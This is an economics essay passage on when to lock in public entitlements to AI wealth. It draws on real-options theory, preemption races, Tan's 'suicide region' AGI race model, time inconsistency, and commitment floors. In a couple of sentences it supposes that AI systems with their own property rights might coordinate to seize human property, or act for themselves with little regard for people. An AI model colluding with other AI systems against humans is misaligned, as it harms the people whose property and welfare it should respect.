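Suppose people decide to sign as soon as *V* reaches some target *V*\*. They will then gain *V*\* − *I* if the window is still open. To value a gain that arrives after *t* years, we multiply it by e^(−*rt*) for the delay and by e^(−*λt*) for the chance that the window closes first. The product is e^(−(*r* + *λ*)*t*), so the risk of the window closing has the same effect as raising the discount rate from *r* to *r* + *λ*. McDonald and Siegel derive this for a project whose value can suddenly drop to zero.

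Nobody knows when *V* will reach the target. Averaged over all the possible dates, the discount factor comes to (*V*/*V*\*)^*b*, where *b* is the power at which *V*^*b* grows, on average, just fast enough to offset discounting at *r* + *λ*. That condition is

(*s*²/2)*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − *d*)*b* − (*r* + *λ*) = 0.

If *d* + *λ* is positive, the equation has one root above 1 and one below 0. A negative *b* would produce a discount factor greater than 1, which makes no sense, so *b* is the root above 1.

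Aiming for *V*\* is therefore worth (*V*\* − *I*)(*V*/*V*\*)^*b*. A higher target increases the gain from signing but also the discount. The value is greatest where 1/(*V*\* − *I*) = *b*/*V*\*, which rearranges to

*V*\* = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1).

People should sign once the ratio of benefit to cost reaches *b*/(*b* − 1). If *r* and *d* are both 4% and *s* is 20%, *V* has no average growth and the equation reduces to *b*(*b* − 1) = 2 + 50*λ*. With no risk of losing the option, *b* is 2 and people should wait until the benefit is twice the cost. A loss rate of 8% a year raises *b* to 3 and lowers the required ratio to 1.5, while a rate of 20% raises *b* to 4 and lowers the ratio to 1.33. The table adds two variations.

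| Loss rate (*λ*) | Ratio with *s* = 20%, *d* = 4% | Ratio with *s* = 40%, *d* = 4% | Ratio with *s* = 20%, *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.73 | Never sign |
| 8% | 1.50 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.33 | 1.77 | 1.50 |

The middle column supports waiting. If *V* is twice as volatile, people should still hold out for a benefit 77% above the cost, even with about an 18% chance of losing the option within a year. The risk of losing the option weakens the case for holding out under great uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

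The right-hand column may be closer to an early stake in AI companies that do not yet pay dividends. People who delay miss no income, so *d* is near zero. With no closing risk, under the standard theory they would wait forever, because they lose nothing by watching *V* for another year. A closing risk of 8% lowers the required ratio to 2. For an entitlement that pays nothing for years, the risk of losing the chance may be the only good reason to sign soon.

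The same equation covers gradual decline. If *V* shrinks by 8% a year on average and there is no risk of a sudden loss, the required ratio is 1.23. That is lower than the 1.5 for sudden closure at the same rate, because *V* shrinks while *I* stays constant. McDonald and Siegel find that even when a project's value will probably fall by 25% over the next year, it can be right to wait until the value is as much as 20% above the cost.

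These results hold only if the loss rate leaves the average growth of *V* unchanged. McDonald and Siegel point out that the economist Robert Merton had found the opposite for options on shares, where a risk of the company's complete ruin makes the option more valuable. Investors in Merton's model hold a risky share only if it grows faster in the years without ruin, and the option holder benefits from that growth. If *V* grew 8 percentage points faster to make up for an 8% loss rate, the required ratio in the first column would rise to about 3.7. But no market compensates people for the risk of losing their leverage. Anyone who argues that fast growth in AI wealth justifies waiting has to explain why the terms on offer would grow with it.

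The ratios also don't translate into the break-even *h* of 1/3, because in the two-period example people learn for certain which of two designs is right. The continuous version instead has a single agreement whose value keeps changing and whose future value always remains uncertain.

### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Fixing entitlements early and waiting are both hard to undo, which was not true of both choices in the forest example. Climate economists faced the same problem when they asked whether governments should cut emissions immediately or wait for better estimates of the damage.

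*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) explains how irreversibility can be a reason both to wait and to act early. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its exhaust cannot get the money back if the damage turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, and the harm they do to ecosystems can be permanent, which is a reason to act. Conventional cost-benefit analysis overlooks both reasons. These omissions bias it in opposite directions, so overall it could favor early action too much or too little.

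Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed this tension between emitting less today and avoiding investment in pollution control that may be wasted. He had already built a three-period model in which pollution never disappears and governments learn more about the damage between their first and second chances to cut emissions. According to Pindyck's summary of the results, faster learning lowers initial emissions if cutting them involves no sunk cost, but if part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower early emissions.

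Signing an entitlement is hard to reverse, like buying scrubbers, but so is losing leverage, like emitting. Advocates on both sides stress that the choice they fear is irreversible. Both are right, so irreversibility alone can't settle the argument, and the size of each loss matters. In the two-period example, guessing leaves people 30 worse off on average than knowing, while missing the window leaves them 60 worse off than guessing. Climate economists who later estimated the two corresponding effects in their field disagreed about which was stronger.

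Even when only one choice is irreversible, it can be hard to tell whether to act early or wait. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) tested a conclusion that many economists had drawn from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, that governments should cut emissions more today if they expect to know more about climate damage later. Ulph and Ulph used conditions that Larry Epstein had published in 1980. One condition guarantees that the prospect of learning calls for more caution now, and another guarantees that it calls for less. The simplest model of global warming satisfies neither. In the working-paper version, they also ran an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information justified smaller cuts today.

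That result makes sense even though the damage is permanent, because a future government that receives bad news about the climate can respond with deep emissions cuts. The present government therefore has less need to insure against every possibility. People bargaining over AI could use the same reasoning only if they could still respond to bad news, and they couldn't if the news was that they had lost their leverage.

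Pindyck also mentions climate models in which a catastrophe arrives at random. He says that this kind of uncertainty has a "very limited effect", because it only raises the effective discount rate. This is the same mechanism that replaced *r* with *r* + *λ* above, but its effect can be large. If people lose the option at a rate of 20% a year, their effective discount rate rises from 4% to 24%.

### How rivals destroy the value of waiting

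All these calculations take as given the chance that the window will close. In practice, that chance depends on what companies and governments do, and they have their own reasons to hurry. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* acknowledges this weakness in models where competitors arrive at an assumed rate, and recommends using game theory to explain why they enter.

Suppose two firms can each enter a market that will belong to whoever enters first. Each would like to wait until the benefit is twice the cost. But if one plans to enter at a ratio of 2, the other can enter at 1.9, so the first does better to enter at 1.8. They keep undercutting each other until being first is no better than being second, and the value of waiting is gone. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, calls this outcome a "preemption trap", in which the investments have a net present value of zero.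 He also finds that if firms can respond credibly to how much their rivals have already built, the threat of a response discourages them from rushing, and waiting keeps some of its value.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applies this kind of model to a race for AGI between two states. Let *V* now be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *p* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a global catastrophe if it is not, and *f* the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. The payoffs are

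leader: (1 − *f*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

follower: *fpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

An unsafe AGI harms everyone no matter who deployed it, so the catastrophe term is the same in both lines and drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*f*)*p*), however bad the catastrophe would be. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/((1 − *f*)*p*). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

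Suppose that *p* is 0.8, *I* is 1, *D* is 20 and the winner takes everything. Leading is better than following if *V* is above 1.25, but deployment is worthwhile only if *V* is above 6.25. If *V* is 3, the leader can expect to lose 2.6 and the follower 4. Both would be better off if neither deployed, yet each prefers leading to following. Doubling *D* to 40 raises the expected losses to 6.6 and 8, and leading is still better by 1.4. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. It could even speed up the race, because when the stakes are higher, a state would gain more from deploying first if it thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's.

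In an ordinary patent race, a firm that waits isn't harmed by its rival's failure. Tan cites earlier work by Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads both firms to hold off, leaving a "sleeping patent". Waiting doesn't give Tan's two states the same protection, because each can still be harmed if the other fails.

Much of this stark result comes from the assumptions. Tan calculates the follower's payoff by assuming that the rival deploys now, with the same chance of safety. But in his model, safety improves with research time, so a state that could persuade its rival to wait would reduce the risk for both. The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the runner-up gets a quarter of the benefits, the threshold for racing in the numerical example doubles to 2.5, and if the two share equally, neither gains by being first. Tan therefore suggests a treaty that shares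 the winner's profits. He thinks reliable monitoring would help while both sides were far from AGI, but could set off a final sprint once one of them got close.

Under the same equations, a public entitlement could also slow the race. If the public received half of the winner's benefits, the threshold would again be 2.5. An early agreement might then help keep the window open for later ones. The entitlement would slow companies more than governments, which may count money paid to their own citizens as part of the prize.

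Racing developers will keep changing the economy while the public studies it, which complicates the decision about when to seek an entitlement. Having a government on the public's side may not be enough. *Quasi-option value under strategic interactions* (2013) analyses two players who make irreversible investments separately and with different information, and finds that a regulator may be unable to use the option to delay. New information can even make the outcome less efficient, which cannot happen to a single decision maker who is free to ignore it. Fujii and Ishikawa (2013), in *Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry and Dixit–Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, show that real option value and the expected value of information, which are equal in the standard one-player model, can differ when there are rivals. In the two-period example with an open window, both are 30. With rivals,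 people could no longer infer the value of the option to wait for an answer from the fact that the answer is worth 30.

People can also compete with one another. Two regions, for example, might each offer a developer a site for a data centre in return for a lasting share of its profits, when the developer needs only one site. A region that waits to learn what the share is worth may lose the deal to the other, so both are tempted to sign early for a smaller share. Steg's solution suggests that the regions could agree beforehand that each will receive half of whatever the other negotiates. Neither would then lose everything if the other signed first, so both could wait with less risk.

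## The case for fixing terms early

There are reasons to sign early besides the risk that the bargaining window will close. Even if people could count on another round of talks, a government or company that had sincerely meant to share the gains might by then see better uses for the money. Both sides would also know who had come out ahead, so it would be too late to insure against losing out.

### A promise its maker will want to break

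Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government can do harm by choosing the best available policy at every moment. The cause is *time inconsistency*, in which a government later wants to abandon a plan that was best when it was made. The idea opened a large field of research and earned the pair the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics (Money and Banking, *Time Consistency*).

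Taxes on capital are a standard example. Suppose a robot factory costs 100 to build and will earn 150. The government promises to take 20 in tax, so investors expect a profit of 30 and build it. Once the factory is standing, they can't recover the 100 by closing it, so they will run it as long as they keep some of what it earns. The government could now raise the tax to 120 without losing any production, and use the money to cut taxes on wages, which do discourage work. Even a government that cares about the investors might think this worthwhile. But investors can foresee this, and if they do, they won't build the factory.

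| | Investors' profit | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise | 30 | 20 |
| Government breaks its promise and surprises investors | −70 | 120 |
| Investors expect the government to break its promise | 0 | 0 |

In symbols, let *t* be the tax, *x* the amount investors build, and *S* the total benefit to society, which depends on both. A government that chooses the tax before anyone builds knows that investors will respond to it. The best tax satisfies

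∂*S*/∂*t* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*t*) = 0.

After investors have built, *x* can no longer change, so the second term disappears and the best tax satisfies ∂*S*/∂*t* = 0. This argument simplifies Kydland and Prescott's two-period proof. The two conditions give the same tax only if taxes don't affect how much investors build, or if a little more building would be worth nothing to society. Better forecasting can't remove the difference, because the government in the example already understands everything.

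Kydland and Prescott mention proposals to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Such a tax could not affect investments the companies had already made, as its supporters argued, but companies that expect more taxes of this kind will invest less in new oil.

The same problem affects any plan to let AI companies build first and settle the public's share once the profits are visible. Companies would have to guess what a future legislature might take, and could hold back from projects that would be worthwhile under known terms. A public stake known in advance may also discourage some building, but it removes the fear of a much larger claim later, so the owners of AI companies also have a reason to want early terms.

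The temptation to break promises about capital taxes may also grow. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) think AI could make today's main taxes irrelevant, first those on wages and then those on consumption, leaving taxes on capital to fund most government spending. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, contrasts the dilemma of taxing capital in the middle of history with the position at its beginning, before any inequality of wealth has emerged. Most of the fortunes of an AI-run economy do not exist yet, so people could still decide some of the rules for taxing them from a position close to that beginning.

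People can also be in the investors' position. They might approve data centres, supply the electricity and accept the automation of their own jobs in return for a promised share of the gains. Once the machines are running, they can't take any of this back, and whoever controls the machines gains by paying less than promised. A cheated investor can at least refuse to build the next factory, but people whose work nobody needs may have nothing left to withhold.

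### Rules and discretion

In economics, this problem became part of a long argument about central banks. Officials with *discretion* choose whatever seems best at the time, while officials under a *rule* commit in advance to a policy, such as a fixed growth rate for the money supply. Stanley Fischer noted in 1988 that discretion had seemed superior until 1977, because officials with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a rule would require.

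Before Kydland and Prescott, supporters of rules for central banks had to find fault with the officials. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, Milton Friedman stressed that officials have imperfect information and imperfect tools, while Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan thought central banks would create too much inflation in order to raise revenue. Kydland and Prescott needed neither assumption. In their model, a central bank can briefly reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. People learn to expect this, so the country ends up with high inflation and no reduction in unemployment. Even though the officials in the model are not "stupid or evil", they would do better if they were bound by a rule.

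Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks one. They also recommended procedures that make rules slow to change, and suggested that Congress could pass fiscal and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. A similar delay for entitlements would give people time to organise against a cut before they lost any money.

The point of waiting is to be able to respond to news, and the obvious drawback of a rule is that it can't. In theory, a rule can avoid this because, as Kydland and Prescott note, a plan can specify in advance what will happen under each set of observable conditions. The triggers that Dynan and colleagues suggest would do this. But nobody can write a trigger for an unforeseen development, and the larger surprises of an AI-run economy may be of this kind.

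Stokey (2003) explains in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that a good reputation can sometimes replace a rule. A government that will need people's trust repeatedly, and values the future enough, can keep its promises without being forced to. This works for a central bank that must face the same public every month, but much less well for a more powerful party that expects to need nothing from people in future.

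Stokey also revives an older argument for rules, that greedy, misguided or short-sighted people sometimes hold office. In her model, a far-sighted government and a short-sighted one take turns at random. If the short-sighted type is likely enough, a simple rule is worth having, because it constrains that type a great deal and the far-sighted type only slightly.

In the two-period example, suppose that a well-meaning future government would grant the right design and a greedy one would grant nothing. People should then sign now if the chance of a greedy government is above 1/3. The same limit applies to the chance that people lose the power to demand an agreement, because both outcomes are equally bad for them.

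### When the stronger side no longer needs people

In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government breaks its promise even though it wants what is best for everyone. Two works from 2025 describe future rulers who may have less reason to care about people's welfare.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people partly because people vote, but also because states need people to function. Governments depend on taxes from people's work, on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, on officials who apply the law with some discretion, and on most citizens obeying voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, though it is easy to miss because no modern state has been without it.

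AI could weaken each of these ties without anyone planning it. Companies replace workers, and states automate their armies and offices, because their rivals do. Elections might continue, but a government that drew its revenue from AI and its security from machines would risk less by ignoring voters or withdrawing their rights. In terms of the factory example, it would have more to gain and less to lose by breaking its promise.

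*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. If AI stalled before it could replace soldiers or officials, governments would still need people, and an agreement could wait. The argument for fixing terms early therefore depends on the forecast that AI won't stall before then.

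Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI with oil. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people produce taxes and profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Governments that rely on oil revenue need taxes less, and many neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it keeps improving, does not run out, and can replace the workers and soldiers whom even an oil state needs.

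Some oil states have done much more for their people than others, however. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 a person in yearly resource income between 1995 and 2014. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back such concessions once the threat passes, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless.

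Norway is the encouraging case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 a person, and the country already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

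This suggests that people should build strong institutions before the money arrives. It is weaker evidence for fixing entitlements early, because Norway did not decide in 1905 how to divide its oil revenue. It had a political system that could decide well later, which is closer to what MacAskill wants for the largest questions.

Companies can also abandon their promises as they grow. OpenAI's original corporate structure was meant to distribute its profits above some limit to the world if AGI came to dominate the economy. Drago and Laine note that by April 2025 OpenAI was already changing this structure to remove the limit. A cap on enormous future profits costs little when a company has hardly any revenue, but it becomes expensive once investors take those profits seriously. However, OpenAI had set the cap itself, and an agreement with a counterparty that could enforce it might have been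 harder to undo.

AI systems acting for themselves might do the same. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi expects that AI systems with their own property rights could eventually coordinate to take human property while still respecting each other's. Shares in every citizen's name would then protect people only if some form of enforcement could stop the AI systems from doing this.

Neither work treats an early entitlement as a full solution. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, among other measures, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. They also warn that state payments can make the political problem worse. Citizens who once funded the government would depend on it for their income, which would give it leverage over them. If they are right, early terms should cover votes and ownership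 as well as cash.

Drago and Laine go further and argue that institutional solutions alone won't be stable. They would rather develop technology that keeps people economically useful, so that governments and companies still have reasons to care about them. If that worked, people would keep their leverage and could safely wait to fix terms. But the technology would have to compete with companies trying to automate everything, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

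### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are possible only while the parties share the same uncertainty. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the United States and China. Either country might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it could take nearly all future resources. Forethought assumes that, without a deal, exactly one of them will do so, leaving the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1.

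The two countries have logarithmic utility, so that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. Going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If *p* is the chance that the United States wins and utility is log₁₀ of resources, its expected utility without a deal is

*p* × log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − *p*) × log₁₀(1) = 4*p*.

A guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units would be just as good to the United States as taking its chances. China would accept 10^(4(1 − *p*)) units for the same reason. At even odds, each country values its gamble at only 100 units, although a half share would give it 5,000. The *surplus* is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country has received the least it would accept:

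*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal is always better for both countries than none, but as their odds of winning become more uneven, the total gain from a deal shrinks and the terms both would accept become more lopsided. Both would accept an even split only if each has at least about an 8% chance of winning.

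Forethought then shows that the two countries should expect the surplus to shrink if they wait, whatever today's odds. If both use all the information they have, neither can predict which way *p* will move next. A country that expected its chance to be higher next month would already have raised its estimate. So the average of the values *p* might take next month equals its value now. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*.

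The surplus is also *concave* in *p*, meaning that its graph bends downward everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, if *p* is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, the average surplus after the change is lower than the surplus before it. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning, and news is equally likely to change that to 81% or 99%. The surplus would be about 8,256 at 81% and 879 at 99%. The average is about 4,568, well below today's 6,016, even though one of the two changes would make the race closer.

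In the case for waiting, information is valuable because it helps people choose the right design, but in Forethought's model it destroys the basis for a deal. Both can be true of the same negotiation. People may want to learn which kind of entitlement will work best before they choose one, but want to agree on how much each side gets before anyone learns who has won.

The size of the surplus depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If both countries cared only about their average resources, each would value an even chance of winning at about 5,000 units, and there would be no surplus. If their utility were the square root of resources, which is less cautious, the surplus would be about 4,900 at even odds and 1,763 at 90%. The model also assumes that the two countries agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each will demand 3,981 units and they can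 still make a deal, but at 95% each will demand 6,310, and the two demands together will exceed the total available.

### What carries over to people

The public's position differs from China's because everyone already knows that machines will do most of the work in an AI-run economy. If automation takes away people's leverage, both sides can see this coming, and a foreseen change has quite different effects from a random one.

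Suppose everyone expects the stronger side to have a 99% chance of prevailing in ten years, and expects no surprises before then. Its chance is already 99% today, because *p* measures the chance of the final outcome and today's estimate includes everything people foresee. The surplus is 879 both now and in ten years, so waiting does not reduce it. Even if the two sides look evenly matched now, the stronger side would insist on at least 9,120 units, leaving people no more than 880.

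That conclusion assumes people won't use the leverage they still have. If they could credibly threaten to stop AI development, their chance of prevailing today would be much better than 1%, and they would lose that better chance by waiting. Even if they could only delay a few data centres, the stronger side should concede something to avoid the delay, as long as the concession isn't worse for it than the delay. These are good reasons to sign early, but they restate the closing-window argument. Anyone who also counts Forethought's shrinking surplus for the same foreseen loss of leverage is counting that loss twice.

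Forethought's argument does apply to whatever nobody can foresee. People might keep their political power long after their labour has lost its value, as pensioners do now, or they might lose that power within a few years. Each surprise about how long they keep it changes *p* and, on average, reduces the surplus.

AI developers also don't know which of them will dominate the industry and which will go bankrupt, so each has some reason to put shares into a common fund now. Altman's proposal that every leading American developer contribute the same percentage would be much harder to agree on once one company dominated. But investors who hold shares in all of the developers are already protected against picking the wrong one, and logarithmic utility probably describes them less well than it describes governments and founders.

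Uncertainty about the size of the future economy may be the most useful kind for people. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units in a rich future or 10 in a poor one, and the two futures are equally likely. Annie cares only about how many units she gets on average, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob therefore promises Annie 30 units in the rich future, and she promises him 8 in the poor one.

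| | Rich future | Poor future | Value to that person without a deal | Value with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie | 130 | 2 | 55 | 66 |
| Bob | 70 | 18 | 31.6 | 35.5 |

The last two columns give the certain amount that each person would find equally good. Both gain, even though the total in each future stays the same.

Most people resemble Bob, because losing their only income would hurt them far more than doubling it would help. Large investors can more easily be like Annie. An entitlement of this kind would guarantee people a decent income if AI proved disappointing, in exchange for a smaller share of a boom. The two sides have to sign before they know which future they are in, because afterwards one of them would only be giving money away. Bob can pay for his insurance with what he already owns in both futures, but people who own nothing in the rich future would have to offer something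 they control today, such as planning permission.

Forethought also thinks early agreements would tend to be fairer, drawing on a result by the economist John Harsanyi. If people who maximise expected utility choose rules for society without knowing which position they will occupy, they will agree on rules that maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Negotiators who already know their positions have less reason to care about total welfare, and the terms depend on what each side can do without a deal. Forethought admits that the parties to real agreements would be only partly ignorant of their positions. AI developers probably know more than the public about theirs, because they see their own models first.

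### Why the stronger side might hold out

The side that is ahead may prefer to delay a deal even if delay reduces the total gain. Forethought accepts that the leader has reason to wait if the two sides always share the surplus in fixed proportions. As the odds change, what the leader would get without a deal rises more in good cases than it falls in bad ones, so its bargaining position improves on average.

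Its reply is that the weaker side can compensate the leader for not waiting. To check this, take the earlier example, in which the leader's chance of winning goes from 90% to either 81% or 99%, and suppose the two sides always divide the surplus equally. If they sign today, the leader gets about 6,990 units and the weaker side 3,010. If they wait, the leader will get either 5,866 or 9,560, which it values as much as a guaranteed 7,490. The weaker side will get either 4,134 or 440, which it values only as much as a guaranteed 1,350 or so.

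The leader would therefore rather wait than accept 6,990. But the weaker side can offer it 8,000 today and keep 2,000, which leaves both better off than waiting. So does any deal that gives the leader between about 7,490 and 8,650. The general principle is the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will claim any joint gain.

To reach an early agreement with AI companies, people may have to make an offer they find unattractive. Someone who holds out for half because half is fair may end up with much less. But if the leading company already has a 99% chance of winning, there is very little left to bargain over, and paying it to sign early would save people only a small amount.

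The reply also assumes that both sides can trust the bargain. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. A leader that expects to be able to break the agreement at will has no reason to hold out. It can sign today, collect whatever people are offering, and break its promises later. This is a reason for people to be a little suspicious if a much stronger side agrees too readily.

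### Deciding before people are wise enough

Forethought thinks the main objection to early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. It distinguishes two kinds of regret. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has lost money but hasn't made a mistake, whereas people who sell a claim to future wealth because they can't imagine wanting it may later realise that the decision was foolish given what they could have known at the time. Societies stop children from signing many kinds of contract for this reason.

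Its most worrying example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers representing a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. Citizens had received their entitlement early enough, but in a form that was easy to lose. An AI dividend that recipients could not sell would avoid this mistake, though people who urgently needed money would have to find it elsewhere.

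Forethought suggests safeguards including caps on how much anyone can commit and rules for voiding clearly unwise deals. It also suggests that early deals could settle only who owns future resources and leave open what the owners may do with them. This would address much of Soares's worry about making present moral opinions permanent. For example, an agreement that gives the public a tenth of all AI profits would leave future generations free to choose their own values, although it would determine who has the money to act on them.

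Relying on future rulers to protect people without a signed agreement would be a much larger gamble than signing one early. In a comment under *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one reader proposed that sufficiently thoughtful agents would later honour the insurance that everyone would have wanted, even if nobody had signed it, but conceded that there is no guarantee that every agent will be like this by the time it matters.

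Because of these dangers, Forethought would allow only the most promising kinds of early deal at first and add others gradually. It considers agreements between great powers the most valuable and the hardest to achieve. Its caution is reasonable for private bets, which individuals can decline without losing what they already have, but a population that declines an entitlement may lose some of what it has.

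## The case for a guaranteed minimum now and the rest later

People who fear both making a bad agreement early and losing the chance to bargain by waiting could settle only a guaranteed minimum now. Later governments and companies could provide more than this minimum but not less.

Some American politicians already favor a similar approach. In Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), the New York politician Alex Bores proposes direct payments that begin only if AI displaces American workers on a meaningful scale. The money would come from a tax on AI use, public stakes in leading AI firms and changes to the tax code. Bores calls the plan an insurance policy. He told Semafor that AI companies may never replace human labour, but that if they did, it would be harder to recover the money afterwards.

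*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that also starts small. Major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3% of their revenue from AI services and some dealings with affiliates, whichever is greater. The rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5%. The money would pay for jobs in fields such as housing construction and elder care. The Sanders bill, by contrast, would take half the stock of the largest AI companies at the start.

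A later Congress could repeal either plan, so neither is a guarantee yet. But both would fix something modest now and let the rest depend on events, and economists have worked out when this kind of commitment is the best available.

### Why the best commitment includes a floor

The main theorem comes from research on saving. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies someone who expects to learn something useful before a decision, but also to be tempted when making it.

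Suppose a woman has 100 to divide between this year and her retirement. She can set rules for herself in January, and in December she will choose how much to spend. By then she will know how badly she needs the money, perhaps because her roof has started to leak. She will also want to spend more than she thought was right in January.

In January she wants to maximise

E[*θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*)],

where *c* is what she spends, *k* is what she saves, *U* and *W* are the benefits she gets from each, and *θ* is how urgent her needs turn out to be. In December she will know *θ*, but she will maximise

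*θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*).

Here *β* is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower *β* means a stronger temptation.

If a court could check *θ*, she could write down the right amount to save for every possible value. But nobody else can observe it, and in December she will have a reason to exaggerate it. So in January she can only rule out some of her later choices. If she rules out none, she will save too little, and if she leaves herself only one, she can't respond to the leaking roof. Amador and colleagues proved that the best set of choices to leave open always requires her to save some minimum amount, as long as there is a limit to how urgent her needs can be.

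This is because temptation affects her choice in the same way as a more urgent need. In December she will choose what her January self would have wanted if the urgency were *θ*/*β*. With *β* at 0.8, an urgency of 1 leads her to spend as though it were 1.25. If real urgency can reach 1.5 but no higher, spending at the 1.25 level might be justified. But once real urgency is above 1.2, she will want to spend as though it were above 1.5, which no real need could justify. Freedom to choose does no good in that range, so she should have to save the same amount in all those cases. The proof shows that the floor should also bind in some cases just below 1.2.

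The best cutoff, *θ*ₚ, satisfies

*θ*ₚ/*β* = E[*θ* | *θ* ≥ *θ*ₚ].

The right side is the average urgency among the cases in which the floor binds, so the best floor is the amount her January self would choose at that average urgency.

For example, suppose *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and both benefits are logarithmic. With *β* at 0.8, the cutoff is 1 and the best floor is 44.4. In the most urgent case, she would save only 34.8 if left to herself, whereas her January self would want 40. The floor makes her save slightly too much in that case, but it stops her from saving too little in others.

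| *β* | Best minimum saving out of 100 | Share of cases in which it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 100% |

A minimum is always part of the best commitment, but it is not always the whole of it. Let *F*(*θ*) be the probability that urgency is no higher than *θ*, and *f*(*θ*) the corresponding density. Amador and colleagues show that a minimum alone is best if and only if

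*F*(*θ*) + (1 − *β*)*θf*(*θ*)

increases with *θ* all the way up to the cutoff. In other words, higher levels of urgency must not become rarer too quickly. With *β* at 0.8, a 1% rise in urgency can reduce the density by up to about 6%. The even spread in the example passes easily because its density doesn't fall at all.

If the density falls faster than this over some range, the saver can do better by also banning the middling amounts of spending that she would choose there. Each case then moves to the nearest amount still allowed. The less urgent cases are much more common, so more cases move towards saving than towards spending. So a floor with complete freedom above it is too simple for some problems. But the condition holds for a wide range of distributions, and for nearly all of them when temptation is weak.

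### From a saver to a society

For entitlements, the January self is people today, and the December self is whoever later divides the output of an AI-run economy. Here *k* is what people receive, and *c* is everything else the later decision-maker might want to pay for, such as more data centres. Unlike people today, that decision-maker will know how valuable the other spending is.

Amador and colleagues make a similar substitution in one of their applications, where a society writes a constitution for a government that will understand the value of public services better than the voters do but will always want to spend too much on them. By the same theorem, the constitution should cap spending. The mathematics is the same whether the disagreement is between two parties or between one person's present and future selves.

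How much discretion to leave depends heavily on the size of the disagreement, however. A tempted saver still cares about her own retirement, whereas a government that no longer needs its citizens, or an AI system acting for itself, might put very little weight on what people receive. In the table, the best floor rises as *β* falls, until at 0.5 it leaves no discretion. The theorem therefore supports a modest minimum with plenty of later discretion only if the later decision-makers will still care quite a lot about people. For anyone who expects them to be indifferent, the same theorem supports fixing nearly everything now.

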